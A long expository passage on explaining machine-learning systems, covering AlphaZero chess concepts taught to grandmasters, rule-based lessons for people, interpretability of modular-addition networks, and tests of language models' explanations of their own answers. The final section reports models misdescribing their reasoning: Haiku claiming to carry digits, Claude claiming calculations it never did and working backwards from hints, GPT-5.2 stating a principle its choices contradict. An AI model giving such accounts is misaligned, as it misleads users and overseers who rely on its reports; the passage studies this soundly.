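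Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept shared by the two puzzles is using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They acknowledge that the common element isn't obvious and that this description may not capture it. They also compared the concept's direction with those for known concepts and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. None of this would help a player to find the bishop move, but the player who studied this concept still improved from none out of four to two out of four.

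### Did the lesson cause the improvement?

The rise in scores is probably more than luck. If the 103 answers are treated as independent, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in fifty. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give it a standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) of 0.12. That is too small, because with eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to 11 extra puzzles, the standard error can't be below about 0.3. This makes the plausible range for the average gain at least as wide as 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. Even that range treats the concepts as 13 separate experiments, although only four people took part. Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

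It's harder to say what caused the rise, because there was no control group. By the third phase, each player had spent a long time on difficult puzzles of an unusual type and had seen a dozen or more answers, many of them quiet moves that a grandmaster would normally reject. They may have learned to look longer at such moves in any position. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think players at this level are less prone to it because they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious.

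That may be true of their own games. But the player who began with no correct answers out of twelve had plenty of room to improve by getting used to the type of puzzle, and gained by far the most. The player with the best first score gained the least. The same pattern would be expected if the first scores were partly luck, since an unusually bad score tends to be followed by a better one.

The student networks did have a control: copies trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. For a similar control with people, some grandmasters could get a lesson of the same length, with AlphaZero's answers to puzzles unrelated to the concept. There are few world champions, but each could act as their own control by studying two concepts and taking a test on four. If their scores rose mainly on the two they had studied, they learned something specific to those concepts, whereas an equal rise on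 all four would mean the lesson taught a general habit.

Without that comparison, the grandmasters seem at least as likely to have picked up a general habit as to have learned the specific ideas. Schut and colleagues say that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. In another of their examples, most players would capture on the side where they are attacking the king, while AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 to regroup on the other side. A grandmaster could get more puzzles right just by taking such moves seriously. This would be a real benefit, and it would have come from AlphaZero, but it wouldn't require 13 separate concepts.

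Another limitation of the scoring is that a player gets a point for choosing AlphaZero's move, whatever the reason. To show a working understanding of the bishop move, the player would also have to say when it fails, for example when Black can ignore the bishop and leave the pawn on h7. A correct answer also doesn't show that the direction found in the network led AlphaZero to the move. Schut and colleagues didn't change the activations along that direction to see whether AlphaZero would play differently.

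The lesson also contained no explanation in words, because the researchers wanted to avoid the errors that a written description might introduce. Chess coaches often teach with themed puzzles too. But without an explanation from the machine, the players did any simplifying themselves. The trial is evidence that experts can learn from well-chosen examples, but it leaves open whether anybody can explain AlphaZero's concepts briefly in words.

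### When a written rule helps and when it harms

Other researchers have tested verbal lessons on much simpler problems, using a control group, which the grandmaster trial lacked. They were aiming for Michie's ultra-strong grade, which requires a machine's lesson to help people more than studying the examples alone.

In 2018 Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues ran the first human trial of this kind. Their program learned the definition of a relationship from examples and wrote it as a logical rule. People couldn't work out the relationship from the examples, but could apply it correctly when they had the rule. In a separate experiment, people found more complex rules harder to understand. They also had more trouble with rules that used intermediate concepts with meaningless names, and AlphaZero's concepts have no names.

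Lun Ai and colleagues then tried teaching a strategy for noughts and crosses, which they disguised as the Island Game. Players claim territories and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. They needed the disguise because in earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, many of the adults already played well and the lessons had no consistent effect.

The program learned a rule for each of three types of position. In noughts-and-crosses terms, a pair is two of your marks in a line with the third square empty.

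- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. They can block only one.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that then lets you use the rule for winning in two.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online. Half saw explanations based on the rules, and the other half saw only the correct answers. The explanations made no difference for winning in one move, but the group that saw them did better at winning in two. At winning in three, that group did worse than it had before the lesson.

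To explain this, Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" with two limits. A rule has to be short enough to learn, and following it has to take less effort than solving the problem directly. The rule for winning in one move doesn't save effort, because people can see a completed line without help. The rule for winning in three moves is too long to learn, and people who remember only part of it may apply that part wrongly.

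They measure the first limit by the number of possible rules that a learner would have to choose between. If a rule has $n$ clauses, each built from one of $m$ templates with up to $j$ conditions, and there are $p$ basic concepts, the number is

$$m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}.$$

In the Island Game, there are $32^n$ possible rules with $n$ clauses. When people described their strategies, the online group rarely used more than two clauses, which allow about a thousand possible rules, and a group of students rarely used more than four, which allow about a million. The full rule for winning in three has seven clauses, which allow about 34 billion.

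The numbers seem more exact than the evidence justifies. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from the same trial they used to support them, and there were only three types of position. The student comparison had just nine people and showed no clear effect. The formula is less convincing than the general point that an accurate rule can make people play worse if they can't hold all of it in mind.

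The limit may also depend on how you teach the rule. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) broke a sorting method into parts, such as merging two ordered lists, and studied the effect of teaching them in different orders. People who also studied explanations of the machine's rules adopted better strategies. A chess concept that is too complicated to teach all at once might likewise become manageable if somebody could break it into stages.

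*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested whether people could apply a strategy learned in one subject to another. The strategy was to choose the test that rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. If one of eight components in a circuit is faulty, a test that splits them four and four gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits. People learned the strategy on electrical circuits, then tried it on blocked water pipes and on finding a number in an ordered list.

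Explanations written by language models gave no advantage over learning from examples. Short explanations written by experts helped only people who had started with higher scores. Before the trial, three language models, including the two that wrote its explanations, had rated the machine-written explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier trials, which they marked down for lacking context and depth. The extra detail made explanations more plausible to these judges but no more useful to learners. The results are exploratory, but they fit the idea of a window, since the people who started with higher scores had more capacity to spare for the lesson.

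### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have learned from machines over a much longer period, though not in a planned experiment. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game astonished him and the commentators. Within a few years, professionals could study with programs stronger than any person.

A change in how people open games of Go shows how they can work out the idea behind a program's moves. Professionals used to avoid invading a corner at the "3-3 point" early in the game, because the invader gets a small territory while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the rest of the board. Programs routinely invaded early. Players who studied these games noticed that the programs left out a pair of moves that people had always played at the end of the sequence. Without those moves, the wall has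 weaknesses that the invader can exploit later, so it's worth less than players had assumed. A student who understands this reason can apply it to new positions and work out when the invasion would be a mistake.

Players may find such reasons more easily if they see more than a program's preferred moves. Schut and colleagues suggest letting grandmasters try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A player who wondered why the bishop shouldn't go straight to e3 could then play the move and find out.

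## Modular addition: a small network explained in full

The researchers who taught AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters couldn't be sure what those ideas were, and they didn't test whether the program used them to choose its moves. Other researchers have come much closer to fully explaining a far smaller network that only adds two numbers. They described its method in a few equations and checked that description by deleting parts of the network.

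The network does the kind of arithmetic people use to add hours on a clock. Four hours after 10 o'clock it is 2 o'clock, because you add 4 to 10 and subtract 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, and subtracting 113 leaves 17.

That is enough to show why 17 is right, so explaining the solution is trivial. Explaining the system is hard, because the network doesn't add and subtract in this way.

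Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 70 comes after 69. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised those pairs but got most of the others wrong. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100 per cent. Researchers call this kind of late improvement "grokking". Memorising can't produce right answers to pairs the network wasn't trained on, so it must have learned a method.

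### Adding by turning a hand

The network's representation of a number can be pictured as a clock with 113 marks and one hand. For the number $a$, the hand moves forward by $k \times a$ marks, where $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. If $k$ is 1, the numbers sit around the clock in their usual order. If $k$ is 14, consecutive numbers are 14 marks apart.

The network stores the hand's position as two coordinates, $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. It does the same for $b$. To add the numbers it has to add the two angles, but it has only the coordinates, so it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

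$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

The network never has to subtract 113, because a full turn brings a clock hand back to where it started.

The network then compares the result with the hand position for each possible answer $c$, using a third identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

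This is 1 if the two hands point the same way and less than 1 otherwise. The network does all this for several frequencies and adds up the results, so the score for $c$ is roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

Its answer is the $c$ with the highest score.

In the 70 + 60 example with $k = 14$, the hand for 70 moves 980 marks, which is eight full turns and 76 marks, so its coordinates are (−0.468, −0.884). The hand for 60 moves 840 marks, which is seven full turns and 49 marks, so its coordinates are (−0.914, 0.405). Applying the first two identities to these coordinates gives (0.79, 0.62), the position of a hand at mark 12. The hand for 17 moves 238 marks, which is two full turns and 12 marks, so it points in the same direction and 17 scores 1.

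The wrong answer 25 scores almost as well. Its hand moves 350 marks, or three turns and 11 marks, so it lands one mark from the right answer and scores 0.9985. The right answer scores only 0.0015 higher, and a tiny error elsewhere in the network could reverse the order. A different frequency wouldn't help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency arranges the 113 numbers around the same marks, so there is always a wrong answer one mark from the right one.

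Several frequencies together do help, because an answer that is close on one clock is usually far away on another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on five, which they call its key frequencies. If all five count equally, the scores for 17 and two of its rivals are:

| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 | Score for 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
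| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

On the second clock, 25 is almost directly opposite 17. The closest competing answers are now 33 and 1, which tie at 2.59, so the margin has grown from 0.0015 to 2.41. With only the first two frequencies, the margin would be about 0.045. The choice of frequencies doesn't seem to matter much. When Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points, each learned its own set of three or four frequencies.

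### Deleting parts of the network

For every pair of numbers, the network scores each of the 113 possible answers, which makes about 1.4 million scores in all. Nanda and colleagues fitted these scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines above, using one adjustable weight for each cosine. This sum accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

A close fit could still be a coincidence or a by-product of some other method. The chess probes had the same weakness, since they showed only that a concept could be read from the network. Nanda and colleagues therefore used interventions, changing or deleting parts inside the network to see whether its output changed as the explanation predicted.

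The researchers began with the output scores, which they split into waves of every possible frequency. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies made the network's error much larger, and deleting all five reduced its performance to chance. Deleting everything except the key frequencies cut the error by 70 per cent.

They then intervened on a layer of 512 neurons further inside the network. According to the explanation, the final step needs only ten quantities from this layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping just those ten halved the error. Removing them and keeping everything else made the network worse than random guessing. They also replaced the outputs of 433 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which increased the error by 3 per cent and didn't change the accuracy.

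Most of what the original network does beyond the cosine formula is noise, so the simplified network, which leaves it out, makes smaller errors. Newton's law predicted orbits better than the network it came from for the same reason. But the noise is still part of the original network, and the formula doesn't describe it.

This matters more when the noise is large. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks that were trained on data with many wrong answers and got only 0.40 per cent of additions right. The researchers measured the positions of the waves in the networks' parameters and used them to build idealised networks, which got 95.8 per cent right. The pattern they found in the parameters was real, but the idealised networks are a very poor description of what the original networks do, because the originals get nearly every addition wrong.

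Anyone can predict the answers of the network that Nanda and colleagues studied by adding two numbers and, if necessary, subtracting 113. The explanation is useful for other predictions, such as what will happen if you delete a frequency. It also helped the researchers see how the network learned. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the clock method, while its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. That accuracy jumped only when the network began to lose the memorised answers. Someone watching the accuracy alone would have thought that the network learned to add suddenly. However, the researchers still couldn't predict when the jump would come.

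### A pizza instead of a clock

A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) found that very similar networks can add in a different way. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then take the point halfway between $a$ and $b$.

On a clock face, the point halfway between 2 and 4 lies on the line from the centre to 3, and so does the point halfway between 1 and 5. The point halfway between 7 and 11 lies on the same line, extended through the centre towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, so the network can work out the sum from the line the halfway point falls on. The regions around these lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues call this method "Pizza" and the original one "Clock".

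The score for each answer is now

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The second factor is the same as before. The first is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, and the method fails when this distance is zero. This happens when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other, such as 12 and 6 or 1 and 7. The centre lies on every line, so all answers then score zero.

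Zhong and colleagues tested this prediction by removing all but one of the circles from networks that added modulo 59. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between $a$ and $b$, and to 32.8 per cent overall. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91.4 per cent, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference in this way, and with three circles it got every answer right.

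They also found that when the pizza network had only one circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for 75 per cent. So an explanation can account for three-quarters of the variation in a network's output and still be wrong about its method.

Some interventions don't distinguish the two methods either. Deleting a key frequency would damage both a pizza network and a clock network, because both use it. To choose between two explanations, you need an intervention for which they predict different results, such as keeping only one circle and testing pairs of numbers that are nearly opposite on it.

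Which method a network learns depends partly on attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different symbols in its input. If the network must weight $a$ and $b$ equally, it averages them, which leads to the pizza method. If the weights can vary with the input, the network can use them to multiply, as the trigonometric identities require. Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one method to the other by adjusting how much the weights varied.

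Many networks didn't clearly fit either description. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in nearly perfect circles, and at most 12 per cent of the deeper ones did. Some placed the numbers along a line or a twisting curve, and Zhong and colleagues didn't explain those methods.

### What the neurons do

Nanda and colleagues also did not know how the layer of neurons turned its inputs into its outputs, though they knew what both were. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for pizza networks.

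Each neuron does something very simple. It adds up its inputs with certain weights, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it isn't. The halfway point gives the neurons the angle $\theta = w(a+b)/2$, but the final score needs twice that angle. Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron shifts the incoming angle by its own amount, $\phi$, and shifts its contribution to the output by almost exactly $2\phi$. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is

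$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\big(0,\cos(\theta+\phi)\big)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)),$$

which is the score that the network needs.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found the same doubling in even simpler networks. A single neuron gives a very noisy indication of the answer, but the noise cancels across neurons because their shifts are evenly spaced. They compare this to a majority vote. They also explain that each neuron ends up with a single frequency because whichever one happens to be strongest and best aligned at the start of training grows fastest and crowds out the others.

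According to *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), earlier work had shown that waves can be used to do modular addition and that networks depend on them, but hadn't fully explained why training produces them.

### One account for all these networks?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one general method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when you divide it by 7, and 10 when you divide it by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

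This doesn't work directly for 113, because 113 is prime. But each frequency gives an approximate clue of the same kind. In the earlier example, frequency 14 narrows the answer to a group that includes 17, 25 and 33. Frequency 35 rules out 25, and frequency 52 rules out 33.

This account also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size, so squaring the size roughly doubles the number needed. For a clock of size 113, their theorem implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer more than 0.4 above every wrong answer, where the maximum score is 4.

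In a second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) looked at where networks place each pair of numbers before the first layer of neurons processes it. A true clock would put every pair on the rim of a circle, whereas a pizza would spread them across the whole disc. The team found discs in both kinds of network, including the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Across 703 trained models, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable by this measure. The team concludes that the clock method "does not occur naturally in practice".

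If the newer account is right, Nanda and colleagues were wrong only about the middle of the method. The network puts numbers on circles, and its final scores follow the cosine formula, but it gets from one to the other by averaging and then correcting rather than by adding angles directly. Applying this account to the original network is an inference, though, because the new experiments used addition modulo 59.

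Whether the networks all use "the same algorithm" also depends on how much detail you include. The general account covers more networks than the clock or the pizza does, but it predicts less about each one. For example, you couldn't use it to predict that, when left with a single circle, one network fails on opposite numbers and another doesn't.

McCracken and colleagues still don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why adding a layer makes a network switch from using all the distinct frequencies (56 for a clock with 113 marks) to using only a few. They find this worrying because mathematicians have understood the task for so long.

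### Turning an explanation into a proof

The strictest test of such explanations is to use them in a mathematical proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) aims to prove statements such as "this network gives the right answer for at least 95 per cent of inputs".

You can always prove how accurate the network is by running it on every input, but this takes a very long time and requires no understanding. If you know how the network works, you can deal with many inputs in one step, which makes the proof shorter. So if an explanation leads to a short proof that guarantees an accuracy close to the network's real accuracy, it must have captured most of what matters.

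Gross and colleagues used a simpler task than modular addition: picking the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, which gives about 17 million possible inputs. They trained 151 transformers on this task, with an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent. The method was easy to describe. The network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the one that gets the most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets about 40 times as much as 47.

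They wrote 102 kinds of proof, which a computer carried out for each network. Three of them show the pattern:

| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof relies on how attention mixes its inputs. If the network is right on certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, it must also be right on the full list. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of a number, and it lowers the guarantee by far more. Other proofs of about the same length guaranteed even less, in some cases almost nothing.

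The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to cover the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either +1 or −1. If they are independent, they mostly cancel and the total is usually around 10. But someone who can't show that they cancel has to allow for a total of 100. In these networks, the main attention pattern was about 620 times stronger than the next one, so ignoring the rest caused little error in practice. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each step separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error became so large that the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

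A guarantee of 70 per cent therefore means that the explanation would still give the right answer 70 per cent of the time if everything else behaved as badly as possible, not that the explanation is 30 per cent wrong. The test does still measure fidelity, since among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be better for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can assess both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation, whatever technique produced it.

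Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up. If so, people could fully understand a network's main method and still have no simple explanation for why it is so reliable.

### How far this has got with larger networks

Yip and colleagues applied the proof test to part of a modular addition network. They interpreted the neuron layer as approximating the area under a curve with rectangles, which let them prove an upper limit on the layer's error without running every input through it.

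By 2026 nobody had done anything similar for a whole language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) says the main obstacle is having to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. It proposes automating this with a crosscoder, a tool that splits the activity of many layers at once into features that people may be able to interpret. The researchers tried it on a tiny language model, with 33 million parameters, that writes simple stories. They got meaningful limits on the error within individual layers of neurons, but the errors for the whole model were too large to guarantee anything. They describe the procedure as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

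*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers another kind of guarantee, for networks that process images. Its algorithms automatically find a small part of a network that provably matches the whole network over a continuous range of inputs. This shows which part matters, but someone still has to work out what that part does.

Modular addition is also an unusually easy case. Researchers can check an explanation on all 12,769 pairs, so it can't fail later on new data, as a simplified model of a larger network might. The mathematics of waves also suits the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that other operations in modular arithmetic would be harder to analyse exactly, because not all of them have a known algorithm to look for. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a network with a single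 task, whereas a language model does arithmetic alongside many other tasks.

### Is the explanation intuitive?

Several researchers think people can understand these methods. Yip and colleagues call the clock method a "human-intuitive algorithm", though they criticise it for leaving out the neurons. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, two of whom had helped to discover the method, call it "completely understandable". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents it to philosophers as a "clever algorithm" that works by combining rotations. Zhong and colleagues consider the pizza method "less intuitive, but comprehensible".

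These opinions come from specialists, none of whom tested whether other people could follow the explanation. Adding by turning a clock hand does seem easy to grasp for anyone who can tell the time. It also meets Dirac's standard, because you can see without calculating any cosines why the network never needs to subtract 113 and why one frequency isn't enough. It's much harder to understand intuitively how hundreds of neurons approximate an integral.

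The clock is the most intuitive version of the explanation, but it may also be the least faithful. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the network doesn't add angles directly, so the clock accurately describes the result but not every step of the computation.

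## A language model's account of its own arithmetic

The modular addition networks produce only a score for each possible answer, so researchers had to examine their internal computations to learn how they add. With a language model, researchers can also ask it to explain in English how it got an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They then asked the model how it got the answer, and its explanation didn't match what they had found.

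### Two paths to 95

Haiku answers 36 + 59 correctly, giving 95 without writing any working. Two paths run in parallel inside the network. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives about 92. The other finds only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Each path raises the scores of the answers that fit it, and 95 gets strong support from both. The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95 (3 away) and 85 (7 away). The estimate can be quite rough, because as long as it is less than 5 away from the true sum, the true sum is the closest number to it with the right last digit.

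The model uses the same memorised fact in text that doesn't look like a sum. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so its 36th volume came out in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Haiku predicts the year in a citation of that volume, the component for "6 plus 9" becomes active. Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the component for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed to 1998.

When asked how it had got 95, Haiku answered that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to make 9, which is the method schools teach. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why this explanation differs from the method the model used. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do the arithmetic internally without such help. Its explanation therefore need not match its method.

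### How the researchers traced the paths

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so studying neurons one at a time reveals little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to reproduce what Haiku's layers of neurons do, using 30 million components called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

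The team gave the model all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99 and plotted where each arithmetic feature was active, to see what it responds to. A feature for last digits appears as a regular grid, and one for the rough size of the sum appears as a diagonal band. For 36 + 59, the team then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand, which left a diagram of the two paths.

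That diagram describes the second network, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The team tested it by changing activity inside Haiku. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the path that estimates size stayed mostly intact, but the answer became 98. This is hard to reconcile with carrying, in which the tens digit depends on the sum of the last digits. The 8 is more puzzling. It would make sense if Haiku had added 9 to itself, but by the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, and Haiku answered 91.

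The method leaves a lot unexplained. The second network's output differs from Haiku's by about a fifth on the team's measure, and the diagram includes these differences as errors that nobody can interpret. The method also copies Haiku's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining where they come from. In the citation example, the team doesn't know what triggers the addition. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic says understanding how the model handles even a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of human work.

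The two-path explanation is therefore also simplified. The part of the computation that the method misses could include a carrying step, though the interventions make it unlikely that Haiku relies on one.

### Good arithmetic, wrong method

Haiku's description of carrying correctly explains why 36 + 59 must be 95, and the same steps work for any other sum. But it is a false account of how Haiku got the answer, except that the model does combine the 6 and the 9.

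Haiku's explanation that it adds by carrying is good enough for checking the answer. For someone learning to add, it is even more useful than an accurate description of how Haiku adds, because carrying is more reliable than estimating.

But the carrying explanation gives the wrong idea of which sums Haiku might get wrong. A person who carries may forget the 1 and answer 85 instead of 95, but can't make that mistake with 31 + 42, where there is nothing to carry. A model that uses two paths could still be off by ten on that sum. If its estimate came out at 79 instead of 73, the nearest number ending in 3 would be 83. A programmer who believed the carrying explanation might test the model only on sums that involve a carry and miss such errors.

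Some explanations are worse, because they neither describe how the model reached its answer nor support that answer. When Anthropic asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which Claude can't easily work out, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation when the researchers could find no sign of one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hint. If the hint was wrong, the reader would then get a wrong answer with working that seems to confirm it. But when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, its written steps did match what the researchers saw inside the model. Readers therefore can't assume that a model's explanation is true or that it is false.

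### Predicting the model from its explanation

Tracing a model's internal activity is slow, and most users have no access to it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test called counterfactual simulatability, which needs only the model's written output. A person reads the model's answer to one question and its explanation, then uses them to predict the model's answers to related questions. Precision is the share of these predictions that match the model's actual answers.

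Suppose a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader then has to predict what it will say about sparrows, robins, penguins, ostriches and bats. The explanation implies a yes for the four birds and nothing about bats, so bats don't count. If the model says that sparrows and robins can fly but penguins and ostriches can't, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct predictions}}{\text{questions the explanation covers}} = \frac{2}{4} = 50\%.$$

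All the model's answers about birds are correct. Its explanation scores badly because the model doesn't follow the rule it gave.

Chen and colleagues found real cases like this. In one, GPT-4's answer was that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. Anyone who read that would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 gave the opposite one.

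The tests used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, GPT-3.5's explanations had a precision of about 77 per cent and GPT-4's had 81 to 84 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the answer made no clear difference. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so the test can distinguish a very bad explanation from an ordinary one.

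Chen and colleagues found that people's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no relation to its precision. Across four explanations of the same question, the correlation was 0.012, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Careless rating doesn't account for this, because different people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.388. If developers train models to write explanations that people like, the explanations may therefore become more convincing but no more useful for predicting the model's behavior.

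The test can miss a false explanation, such as Haiku's claim that it carries. A reader who believes this claim will expect Haiku to answer other sums correctly. If it does, the explanation gets a precision of 100 per cent even though it describes the wrong method. Precision measures how often the reader's predictions match the model's answers, so it exposes a false method only on questions where the real method would give a different answer.

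### Do explanations help with newer models?

A precision of 80 per cent is less impressive if the reader could have predicted 78 per cent of the answers without an explanation. In more recent studies, readers therefore make predictions twice, before and after seeing the explanation.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 people predict its answers to new questions. With explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, though the participants felt much more confident. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that clearly applied to the new question, but sometimes they misled people. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant relied on that detail to predict wrongly about police officers.

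Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. The explanations helped the models much more than they helped people. A stronger model improved by about 15 percentage points and a weaker one by about 30. But on the questions that people also answered, the model agreed with the human predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, so an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person.

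That is a reason to be cautious about the most encouraging result so far, which used only language models as predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained its decision. A predictor then had to predict what the model would decide about another patient who differed in one or two respects, such as age. The study used 7,000 such pairs across seven subjects.

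Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removed. If $A_0$ is its accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ its accuracy with it, the share is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

For example, if an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, its mistakes fall from 30 in 100 to 20, so the explanation has removed a third of them. The explanations helped for all 18 models, removing between 11 and 37 per cent of the mistakes and raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points.

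No explanation could prevent every mistake in predicting a model's answers, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of self-explanations need to allow for this. Mayne and colleagues estimated that always knowing the most likely answer of Qwen3-32B, an open model, would have removed 78 per cent of the mistakes, while the model's explanations removed 36 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the mistakes that remained after the explanations.

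Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Its stated principle fits only the first choice, while a preference for sparing women would fit both. Unlike the explanation about carrying, this one would badly mislead someone deciding whether to trust the model.

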